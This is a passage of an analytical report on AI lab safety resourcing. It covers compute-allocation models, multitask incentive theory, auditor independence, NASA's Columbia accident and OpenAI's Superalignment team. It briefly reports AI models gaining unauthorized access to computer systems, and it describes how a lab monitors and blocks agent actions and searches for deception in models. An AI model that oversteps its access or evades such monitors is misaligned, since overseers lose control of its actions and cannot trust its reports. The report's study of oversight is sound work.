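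In the second, X_s is the compute used for safety, A is its productivity, and α is how strongly safety responds to more of it. The result, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, which correspond to a probability of s/(1 + s). Odds of 4 to 1, for example, are a probability of 80%. The last symbol, θ, is how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. When θ is positive, better performance reduces safety unless the developer puts more compute into safety. This safety tax is large when θ is high and small when θ is low. There is no tax when θ is negative, because stronger systems are then easier to make safe.

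A developer's chance of winning the contest equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own spending. They found that when the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is less than α/β, and less likely if θ is greater.

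For example, if a developer responds to lower prices by doubling both kinds of compute, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 1/2 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, which is odds of 4 to 1. If θ is 1/2, the odds rise to about 4.8 and the chance to 83%. If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 2.8 and the chance to 74%, even though the developer has doubled its safety compute and kept the same split.

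So a lab can't show that safety is keeping up with performance just by holding safety's share of compute constant. Suppose it has 5 units of compute for safety and 95 for performance, then doubles the 95 to 190. If θ is 2, it needs 20 units of safety compute, four times as much as before, to stay equally safe, which raises safety's share from 5% to 9.5%. If θ is 1/2, it needs only about 7 units, and the share can fall to 3.6%.

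Nobody has measured θ well, and it probably differs from one danger to another. The benchmark results that Ren and colleagues collected give a rough indication. More capable models repeated fewer common misconceptions but knew more about weapons, which would fit a low or negative θ for accuracy and a high one for misuse. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have much less evidence about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does.

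In this model, a modest lead for a careful lab doesn't reliably make the world safer. If a subsidy makes one developer's compute cheap enough, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can concentrate on safety. The chance of a safe outcome then approaches 100%. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the race is still close and the favored developer uses much of the gain to improve performance. Subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more concerned about safety than the others often reduces safety too.

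### Adding customers to the model

Jensen and colleagues leave out the compute that serves customers, which is one place a lab could find more chips for safety. Gan's model includes it. A regulator decides how one lab divides its compute among capabilities research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), and the shares must sum to one:

x + s + i = 1

Gan assumes that a lab running at full speed gives capabilities research 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%. The model begins when AI can take over programming and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the lab's compute doubles every six. If F is the model's capability, which rises from 0 to 1, its rate of progress is

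dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total compute, so xK is the part that goes to capabilities research. The function φ(F) is how productive research is when researchers can use a model of capability F, and it grows tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is how strongly progress responds to compute. If ε is 1/2, a lab that halves its capabilities share keeps √(1/2), or about 71%, of its pace.

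Even a large cut therefore causes a limited delay. If the lab halves the capabilities share from the beginning, it finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months instead of about 4. With growth, the delayed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, which makes up some of the lost time.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces every later danger:

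hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, given that it hasn't happened yet. The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, so the total danger from this term grows the longer the lab stays at that level. The term k(F) is the danger of each step up in capability, which is the same whether the lab takes the step quickly or slowly. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both terms.

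In the model, safety compute has diminishing returns. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from AI systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth.

### Whose chips should safety take?

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, capabilities research stays on schedule and customers get less service until the period ends. If it comes from capabilities research, capabilities progress slows. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer exposed to danger at each level, and customers wait longer for better models.

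Customers also wait for chips. When the period ends, capabilities research no longer needs its half of the pool. If customers can use all of that half, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay deprives them of a lot of compute. If they can't use more than 45%, delay mainly makes them wait longer for a better model.

Gan compares the options by how much hazard each removes for a given loss of services to customers. The table gives the effect of moving one more percentage point of the pool to safety. Customers have already given up some chips in the starting split, which gives capabilities research 50%, safety 14.8% and customers 35.2%. Hazard is the total over the whole period, and services are in the model's own units.

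| Source of the chips | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Slowing capabilities research removes about 25% more hazard in either case, because the extra learning time outweighs the longer exposure. But customers become the better source of extra safety compute once they would receive more than 63.5% of the pool after the period ends, which is the break-even point.

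The threshold depends on several assumptions, and some real figures favor taking chips from research. Losing one percentage point of the pool slows capabilities research less when it already has a large share. Gan finds that if capabilities research starts with more than about 64% of the pool, it is the better source of chips however many customers could use later. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, but it also covers free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capabilities research alone may be lower.

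The value customers place on extra service matters even more. In the model, this value grows with the square root of the quantity of service, so quadrupling the service only doubles its value. If the value grew with the fourth root, the lab would always lose less by taking chips from research. If it grew with the three-quarters power, the lab would lose less by taking them from customers, even if customers could use none of the freed chips. Estimates of how buyers respond to the price of language models suggest that the value of extra service falls off quickly, which again favors taking chips from research, but these estimates cover only the short run.

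A manager who wants to protect profits may reach a different answer. The regulator in the model minimizes the chance of catastrophe within a limit on lost services, and the lab has no goals of its own. Rivals don't respond to what the lab does. Instead, the model represents them with a rule that no stage of progress may come more than 12 months late. A real lab that fears losing its lead could value capabilities research well above what it adds to customers' services.

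### What the catastrophe figures assume

In Gan's model, extra safety compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. If customers instead give up a constant share of chips throughout the period, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%.

Timing accounts for the rest of the drop to 51%. In the best schedule Gan found, safety's share starts at more than a third of the pool and falls back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less when the lab takes chips from them early, because the pool is smaller and the models are weaker.

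Once the schedule is this good, also taking chips from capabilities research adds at most 0.91 percentage points in the baseline. Under those conditions, a safety team would gain more from getting its compute early than from changing which department gives it up. With a 65% research share, though, taking chips from research adds up to 8.5 points.

These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. The 75% comes from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulating AI development by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and repeats the calculation from 25%, where the same policy lowers the chance to 14%. From 10%, the chance falls to about 5%.

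The results move together because the policy removes about the same proportion of the danger each time. Write H for the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

When the probability falls from 75% to 51%, H falls by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.71. Starting at 25%, H also falls by almost half, from 0.29 to 0.15. The model can't be used to determine which starting level is right, because that level is an input.

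The size of the cut in risk also depends on an assumption. Gan took another number from the worked example, a 40% risk under stricter safety rules, and interpreted it as the result of an initial 12-month pause. That determined how productive safety research had to be. If the pause lowered the risk to 30% instead, the best customer-funded schedule would lower it to 43%. If the pause lowered it only to 50%, the schedule would lower it to 58%. The model is not evidence that safety research works well, because the usefulness of that research is one of its assumptions.

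The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the top experts, for instance because a controlled system can then help align its successors. In one variation, the danger of operating the strongest model continues at its full rate after that point and declines only as safety knowledge grows. With the same service budget, the chance of catastrophe stays above 98% under every policy Gan tested for that case. The model is more useful for comparing ways to divide chips than for predicting outcomes, and the comparison between customers and research seems less sensitive to the assumed risks. Changing the starting probability doesn't move the 63.5% threshold, and letting the danger continue raises it by less than three percentage points.

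### When safety work also speeds up capabilities

In a second exercise, Gan drops the assumption that safety compute adds nothing to capability. The regulator must now choose fixed shares before knowing which of 13 possibilities describes how safety research works. In ten of them, safety compute doesn't advance capability, though it may be more or less productive, or its lessons may carry over poorly to stronger models. In the other three, each unit of safety compute also counts as a fifth of a unit of capabilities research.

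Gan judges each fixed choice by its regret, which is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the truth. Without the spillover, regret is never more than 0.28 percentage points, because the best shares barely change with the productivity of safety research. With the spillover, regret reaches 5.9 percentage points even under the smallest service budget.

Suppose customers can use all the freed chips, and the regulator gives 50% of the pool to capabilities research and 14.5% to safety. The spillover makes capabilities research about 1.8% faster than full speed, so the period ends about six days early. Customers then get their larger share of the chips sooner and lose less than the regulator allowed for. A regulator that knew about the spillover would have used the difference to give safety more compute, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 58.7% under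 the fixed shares to about 53.2%.

The spillover does little damage in this case, since the chance would have been 58.1% without it. In the dispute over RLHF, Habryka regarded faster progress as the main harm. But in Gan's model, faster progress benefits customers, and it harms safety mainly by giving researchers less time to learn before each new level. The model leaves out other companies that could copy the method or join the race, and people outside the lab who need time to prepare. If those effects are large, spillovers are probably worse than the model implies.

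The exercise also assumes that the regulator can see which chips are used for safety work. But a lab could raise its reported share of safety work by relabeling work it would have done anyway to improve its product.

### When staff time runs on chips

A lab used to be able to hire more safety researchers without taking many chips from other teams, because much of their work was reading, writing code and thinking. AI agents now do part of that work, and they run on the same chips the lab uses to train models and serve customers.

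OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the $22 an hour that each agent cost in Wen and colleagues' alignment experiment, $2,400 would pay for about 109 hours of agent work, enough to keep more than four agents running around the clock.

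Serving its own researchers costs OpenAI less than list price. But if customers are waiting for capacity, the company gives up roughly the list price in sales when its staff use the chips. A team of 100 safety researchers working at the median rate would then cost it up to $240,000 a day in lost sales. The cost is much lower when the chips would otherwise sit idle, for example at night, so a safety team willing to wait for those hours could do a lot of work cheaply.

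Headcount becomes a poorer guide to effort as a result. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, so safety has 10% of the researchers. If managers allow each safety researcher $1,000 of AI labor a day and each capabilities researcher $3,000, safety gets $100,000 of the $2.8 million daily total, or 3.6%. The lab could cut its safety effort this way without dismissing anyone, and an outsider counting employees would see no change.

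Agents already use a noticeable share of research compute. In the week when safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes. The two figures may overlap, since agents can also do safety research. By August, more than 90% of the company's AI research and development involved at least collaboration with Claude, IT之家 reports, although Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. A safety team with a small compute allowance would therefore be at a disadvantage in nearly all its work.

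More agents also mean more to monitor. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed over a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that a system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If the compute for this monitoring comes out of the safety team's allowance, every expansion of automated capabilities research leaves less for other safety work. A lab could avoid that by taking the monitoring compute from the allowance of the team that runs the agents.

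Gan's baseline assumes that, with the same compute, research using the strongest model advances capability ten times as fast as research using the weakest, but that safety research gains nothing from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest the baseline is too pessimistic about safety research, at least for failures that are easy to measure.

In Gan's baseline, safety should get more compute relative to customers early on, even though waiting might let better agents do more safety research per chip. This could reverse only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period. Even that might not be enough, because knowledge that arrives late can't reduce dangers the lab has already passed through.

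## How pay, careers and authority shape safety work

A lab can give its safety team plenty of chips and still get little useful safety research, because people choose what to work on partly by what their employer rewards. Economists describe a multitask problem, in which rewards for an easily measured task draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. This can happen without the bad motives that critics often blame.

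### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers might work harder on the basic skills that tests measure but spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which tests mostly miss. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher went further and gave students the test answers.

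The same reasoning applies to a researcher who puts effort t1 into capabilities work and t2 into safety work. Suppose the personal cost of this effort is

½(t1² + t2²) + γ·t1·t2

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the last. The number γ is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. At 0 the tasks don't interfere at all, and at 1 only the total amount of work matters. The researcher receives a1 for each unit of capabilities work and a2 for each unit of safety work, whether in money, career prospects or satisfaction, and works on each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

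a1 = t1 + γ·t2

a2 = t2 + γ·t1

Solving these for safety effort gives

t2 = (a2 − γ·a1)/(1 − γ²)

If γ is 0.5 and the rewards for capabilities work (a1) and safety work (a2) are both 1, the researcher does 0.67 units of each. If the company raises a1 to 1.5, capabilities effort doubles to 1.33 and safety effort halves to 0.33. At an a1 of 2, safety work stops. Managers may not see why safety work fell, because the company never cut the reward for it.

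A company that understood this would hold back its rewards for capabilities work. Suppose it can't measure safety work at all, so that the researcher's a2 of 1 comes entirely from personal concern about AI, but it can measure capabilities work perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward then reduces to

a1 = (value of a unit of capabilities work) − γ × (value of a unit of safety work)

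If a unit of safety or capabilities work is worth 2 to the company, it should set a1 at 1, half of what a unit of capabilities work is worth. But a company may value a unit of safety work at only 1, because outsiders would bear much of the harm from an accident. It would then set a1 at 1.5 and get half as much safety work. That choice would be right by the company's own standard, but the public would be worse off.

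When γ is 1, it can be best to offer no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who could easily promise a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but who also wants careful work that no contract can describe. If the careful work is essential, any such bonus would lead the builder to neglect it, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price.

Some evidence from fast-food restaurants fits the theory. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to ownership. A franchisee has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value, while a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might run it down.

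### Separate jobs for hard-to-measure work

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. In their model, each task should belong to only one worker. One should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives and a heavier workload. The other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker incentives. The employer can then reward the first worker generously without tempting the second to neglect the hard-to-measure tasks.

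In the example above, two researchers with mixed jobs and rewards of 1.5 and 1 produce 0.67 units of safety work between them. If one of them does only safety work, that person produces 1 unit, however much the company pays the other for capabilities work. But capabilities output then falls from 2.67 units to 1.5 unless the company raises the other researcher's reward.

This result favors a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on product results. But Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can regroup tasks. A factory worker, for instance, can always trade quality for speed. Much alignment training is similarly hard to split between teams, because the same piece of work often serves both safety and capabilities.

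The job-design model also leaves out knowledge shared between teams, because it assumes that doing one task doesn't help with another. A lab that separated the jobs completely might protect its safety researchers' time but lose some of the benefit of employing them in-house.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's treatment of motivation is harder to correct. They accept that people do some work without incentive pay, but they treat that willingness as fixed. Bonuses may matter little to someone who joins a safety team out of fear of a catastrophe. But generous pay may attract people who care less about the problem, or gradually change the views of those who do care, and their model includes neither effect.

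Assigning safety and capabilities work to different researchers also leaves the multitask problem with whoever manages both teams. That person has to divide money, chips and attention between work that produces revenue and work that may prevent a disaster. If the board judges the chief executive mainly on revenue, the safety researchers may work only on safety and still have too few resources.

### Shares in the company

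Labs pay many of their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026, in *Anthropic files for IPO*, that a public listing could let some Anthropic employees sell equity they had earned.

Equity probably has little effect on a safety researcher's daily work, because one person's work hardly moves the share price of a large company. It could matter more when the researcher advises on a decision that does move the price. For example, a researcher with $5 million in shares might have to recommend whether to postpone a release by three months. If the delay lowered the company's value by 4%, the researcher would lose $200,000, while a university scientist who gave the same advice would lose nothing.

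Shares also give staff a reason to prevent accidents, since a public disaster would lower the share price. Like the franchisee, an employee with shares has a stake in the long-term value of the business. But that stake covers only the company's own losses. It gives staff no reason to prevent harm that nobody can trace to the company, and a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, however much damage others suffer.

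There is good documentation that safety staff hold equity, but only inference that it has changed anyone's judgment about safety. That inference is hard to test because even colleagues can rarely see a person's reasons for favoring a release. The best-documented pressure through equity is on people leaving a lab. OpenAI's exit agreements once put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they wouldn't promise not to criticize the company.

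A company can limit this pressure by giving authority to people without shares. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes OpenAI's original structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the business and most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in it. Anthropic relies partly on its legal form as a public benefit corporation, which requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggests that this duty could lead some investors to value the stock at a discount. Employees who own shares would bear part of any discount, so they could lose money because of a rule meant to protect the mission.

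### Promotion and the choice of problems

Outsiders know little about how labs decide whom to promote, because performance reviews are private. But the multitask model predicts that problems would arise where good work is hard to recognize. A manager comparing two safety researchers can easily see that one built a filter the company now uses. The other may have spent the year looking for signs of deception in an AI model and found none. That researcher may have done excellent work on an honest model or poor work on a deceptive one, and the manager may have no way to tell which.

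Rewards can distort which safety problems researchers choose, as well as whether they work on safety or capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. A researcher could earn a promotion for improving the score on such a benchmark, even if the next model would have scored higher anyway. It is unknown whether this happens often at any lab.

There is better evidence that commercial and practical demands affect what safety teams study. For example, some of OpenAI's human-feedback researchers moved into product work, and Anthropic's interpretability team turned to nearer-term projects. These changes don't prove that incentives distorted anyone's judgment, and the most important safety work may well be building monitors that work soon.

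The main public evidence for the claim that a lab denied important safety research the resources it needed is testimony. When Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", as Salib reports. Leike was in a good position to know how much compute his team received, but he had also lost an argument over resources, and managers tend to think their own work deserves more. Internal records of what the team requested and received would be better evidence than either side's account.

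### Permission to publish

A lab has legitimate reasons to review its researchers' papers before publication. A paper on safety training may reveal valuable methods to competitors, and a paper on dangerous abilities may help readers acquire them. But the lab can also use the review to withhold results that would embarrass it, and outsiders usually can't tell why a result was withheld.

Labs do publish some unflattering findings, such as Google's account of its accidental training penalty and Anthropic's account of its models' unauthorized access to computer systems. These publications are evidence against complete suppression, but they reveal little about how much the companies withhold, because an unpublished finding leaves no public record. According to secondhand reports, safety researchers at Google DeepMind have had difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is weaker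 testimony than Leike's because the researchers haven't spoken publicly under their own names.

Limits on publication also affect careers, because a researcher with few public papers has less to show other employers and so depends more on the current one's good opinion. A lab might want such limits even if it had nothing to hide. Holmstrom and Milgrom find in their theoretical work that employers should restrict outside activities most severely when work inside the firm is hard to measure and reward, because outside work would otherwise draw effort away from it. Safety research is hard to measure and reward, so a lab could have an efficiency argument for rules that make its internal critics more dependent on it.

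### Who can delay a release

Staff who can find problems in a model don't necessarily have the power to stop it. OpenAI documents some stopping points, such as the alignment tests that could have blocked Astra from internal use. Publishing such a rule makes it more awkward for managers to ignore a bad result. But readers can't tell from the rule whether safety staff could insist on a delay if the chief executive disagreed, or who decides when a result is bad enough to stop a model.

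OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows the risk of relying on formal authority. The nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and tried to use it, but Altman returned and the board's safety-focused members lost their seats, as Salib recounts. Having no financial stake may have made those directors freer to act, but they didn't have enough support to make the decision last.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary shareholders that is meant to keep the company to its mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's prospectus to mean that the founders keep control through a special class of share, and that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On this reading, the Trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. Mowshowitz expects it to act as a good governance body rather than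 one devoted to AI safety. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

If that interpretation is right, the employees' role could help or hurt safety. Some took the job because they worry about AI, and employees understand the models better than most trustees could. But their shares would fall in value if the company gave up a lead.

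### Influence from inside

Supporters of in-house safety work reply that safety staff at a lab respond to the company's rewards but also take part in its decisions, which outsiders can't do. Salib, although very critical of OpenAI, describes it as arguably the best place to be for someone who hopes to sound the alarm if a dangerous system arrives.

Under the formula for dividing compute, priorities of 19 for capabilities and 1 for safety gave safety 5% of the chips. If safety staff persuaded managers to double the weight on safety, its share would rise to 2/21, or 9.5%. If a safety researcher's effort fell by half under pressure from rewards, as in the multitask example, but the researcher helped win this increase, the company might still do about as much safety work as before. If the persuasion changes a policy, the benefit can continue after the researcher leaves.

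Safety concerns have visibly changed how labs work, as with Google's policy of not penalizing written reasoning and OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face incident. Most examples involve how a lab trains, tests or monitors a model. Documented cases of safety staff preventing a profitable release that executives wanted are much harder to find. However, successful private advice would leave little trace, and a company might never propose a release it knew the safety team would oppose.

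Resignation is another form of influence. Salib argues that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the other co-head of Superalignment, could easily have moved to well-paid capabilities work, so their departure suggested they meant what they had said about the danger. He concludes that such people would leave only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. That conclusion is too strong, because a safety researcher might also leave over a leadership dispute or because another lab offered better conditions for the same research.

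Resigning in protest requires sacrifice, so it is more informative than a complaint from someone who stays. But a person can give this warning only once, and the company then has one fewer internal critic. Someone who hopes to be heard at a decisive moment has a reason to let smaller matters pass, and can do so for years, believing that moment hasn't come.

### Auditors who also sell advice

Direct evidence on how incentives affect AI safety staff is scarce, but accountants have argued about a similar conflict for decades. A public company pays an outside firm to audit, or check, its accounts. The same firm may sell the company other services, such as advice on computer systems or taxes. The auditor then learns more about the client but also has more to lose by displeasing it.

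Simunic (1984), *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence*, is the usual reference for the benefits of combining auditing and consulting. Friedman and Mahieux, in *How Is the Audit Market Affected by Characteristics of the Nonaudit Services Market?*, cite it for the possibility that consulting improves audits, for instance because consultants and auditors at the same firm share what they know. Clients who paid more for consulting also paid more for auditing, which early researchers took as evidence for this. If shared knowledge made each unit of audit work cheaper, clients might buy enough more of it to raise their total audit bill.

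But a company with complicated accounts may need more auditing and more consulting even if neither helps the other. Athey and Stern warned about the same problem in studies of complementary business practices. When later researchers estimated audit and consulting fees jointly, they found no direct effect of consulting fees on audit fees, which removed much of the support for the shared-knowledge explanation.

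Two 2002 studies of the threat to auditors' independence reached conflicting results. In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) took data on audit and non-audit fees from the statements that American companies send to shareholders before votes, and looked for signs that managers had manipulated reported profits. One was large discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to move profit from one period to another. Another was earnings that only just beat expectations. Both were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services, and less common at companies that paid more for the audit itself.

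DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were less likely to warn that it might fail. Auditors are supposed to give this warning, called a going-concern opinion, when they doubt that a client can stay in business, and struggling clients very much want to avoid it. DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between the fees and the warnings. They suggest that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed whatever an auditor could gain by pleasing the client.

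The two results could both be right. An auditor might give way on an estimate that nobody will question but refuse to hide an approaching bankruptcy that will soon be public. The first result is less secure, however. Ashbaugh and colleagues (2003) repeated the analysis and got different results for accruals once they adjusted for each company's performance. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts. Overall, they found no systematic evidence that auditors violated their independence when clients bought more consulting from them.

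A later study, *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* (Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer, 2021), is closer to the multitask problem because it concerns attention rather than loyalty. It compared local offices of audit firms. Where an office put more emphasis on selling other services to its audit clients, more of those clients later had to correct their financial statements. The pattern also appeared among clients that bought very little consulting. Auditors had little consulting income to lose from those clients, so distraction seems a better explanation than fear of losing business. This suggests that a lab's growing product business could weaken its safety work even if nobody pressed a safety researcher to change a conclusion.

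The U.S. Congress acted before most of this evidence was available. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing it in 2000 and $27 million from other services, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Separating Auditing from Consulting*. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* barred audit firms from selling their audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and acting as management. Most other services require advance approval from the client's audit committee, a group of its directors.

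The act also requires the partner who leads an audit to give up that client after five years. It bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. These rules are meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with a client or going easy on a possible future employer.

The separation is only partial, because clients still pay for their own audits and auditors can still sell advice to companies they don't audit. Consulting accounted for 70% of the four largest firms' revenue in 2017, up from 40% in the wake of the act, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Friedman and Mahieux show with a model that a ban can raise or lower audit quality. Consulting prices rise because fewer firms are allowed to advise each client. A high-quality auditor may then audit only the riskiest company and sell expensive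 advice to the others, leaving a medium-risk company with a cheaper and less careful auditor. Rules that separate safety work from capabilities work could have similar side effects if they changed which work the best people found worth doing.

Safety teams differ from auditors in several ways. An audit firm has many clients and can survive losing one, while a safety researcher has one employer. An auditor also signs a public opinion and faces lawsuits if it is badly wrong. DeFond and colleagues credit these pressures with keeping auditors honest. Safety teams inside a lab face weaker versions of them, so the reassuring result for auditors may not apply to them.

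Safety staff also help build what they examine, which the act forbids auditors to do. An auditor who designs a client's accounting system would later have to judge their own work. But alignment researchers are supposed to change the model, so a similar ban would defeat much of the purpose of employing them. The auditing evidence applies best to the people who test a finished model and advise on its release.

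### NASA's safety office and the Columbia accident

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) treats NASA's organization as a cause of the accident alongside the foam, and much of its criticism concerns the dependence of safety staff on the program they were supposed to check.

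The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's space centers, and its budget determined how much safety work it could buy. In the Board's view, programs therefore sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The Board found that this dependence limited safety staff's ability to oversee operations and communicate problems.

Reporting lines also overlapped. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. The chief ran a review for headquarters before each launch while advising the program's manager on safety, and so had to independently assess their own activities.

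Besides the problems with money and reporting lines, safety staff couldn't do detailed analysis of their own, so in meetings they could only approve the program's engineering or argue against people who nearly always had more information. After the foam strike, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have provided the proof. The Board thought managers should instead have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff sat in on the main groups that discussed the damage but were largely silent.

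The Board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could waive those standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over all the program's safety staff.

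These recommendations go further than Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on job design. NASA already had people who worked only on safety, in line with that advice, but the program still controlled their funding and the decisions they were meant to influence. A lab with a separate safety team could be in the same position if product managers set the team's budget and decide when its warnings justify a delay.

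The Board recommended distance, but it also complained that NASA had separated system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, and that the safety engineers had too little power to affect the shuttle's design. So NASA's safety staff were too dependent on the program for money and too far from its technical work. An AI lab could avoid both problems by giving safety researchers close access to the people who train models, and funding the safety research from a budget that those people don't control.

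The Columbia findings are limited as evidence because the Board, like most accident investigators, studied one organization that had failed, and similar arrangements may exist in organizations that never have an accident. But reviews in 1986, 1990 and 2000 had also urged NASA to make its safety staff more independent, so the diagnosis wasn't just a product of hindsight. NASA had rejected or only partly followed that advice for nearly two decades, which suggests that recognizing the problem isn't enough to fix it.

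NASA was not run for profit, yet schedules and shrinking budgets still led its managers to discount warnings, so making an AI lab a nonprofit would not remove this pressure. A lab may also have less reason to listen to warnings than NASA did. A shuttle accident was a disaster for NASA itself, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people with no connection to the company that built it.

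The shuttle program also had written requirements. Foam wasn't supposed to come off the tank, so each piece that did was a violation that an independent authority could have refused to waive. AI labs have few standards that precise for a model's honesty or its willingness to follow instructions. A safety office with full authority to stop a release would still have to decide when to use it, often based on ambiguous test results.

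## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company admitted that it had no solution yet and publicly promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This promise appeared to give the team's researchers better protection than NASA's safety staff, who depended on a budget that the shuttle program controlled. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike. Ten months later, both had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

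Outsiders know more about OpenAI's safety teams than about any other lab's, largely because so many people left them and described what had happened. Much of the evidence therefore comes from former employees, who are one side of a dispute with the company.

### How much compute Superalignment received

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received close to a fifth of the company's July 2023 compute, according to six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune for Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The team had about 25 members at the end. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between reviews. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others took part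 in the decisions, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In December 2023, the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the problem Wen and colleagues later gave to AI agents. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and a staff revolt led to his return. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed away from work afterward and played no part in directing the team. He had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. The sixth source said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, since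 a team already short of chips could have received even fewer once Sutskever was absent.

According to a summary in the newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 found that the team got only about 1–2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. The magazine relied partly on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Both men had fallen out with Altman, so the article as a whole calls for some caution, but the figure fits what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier.

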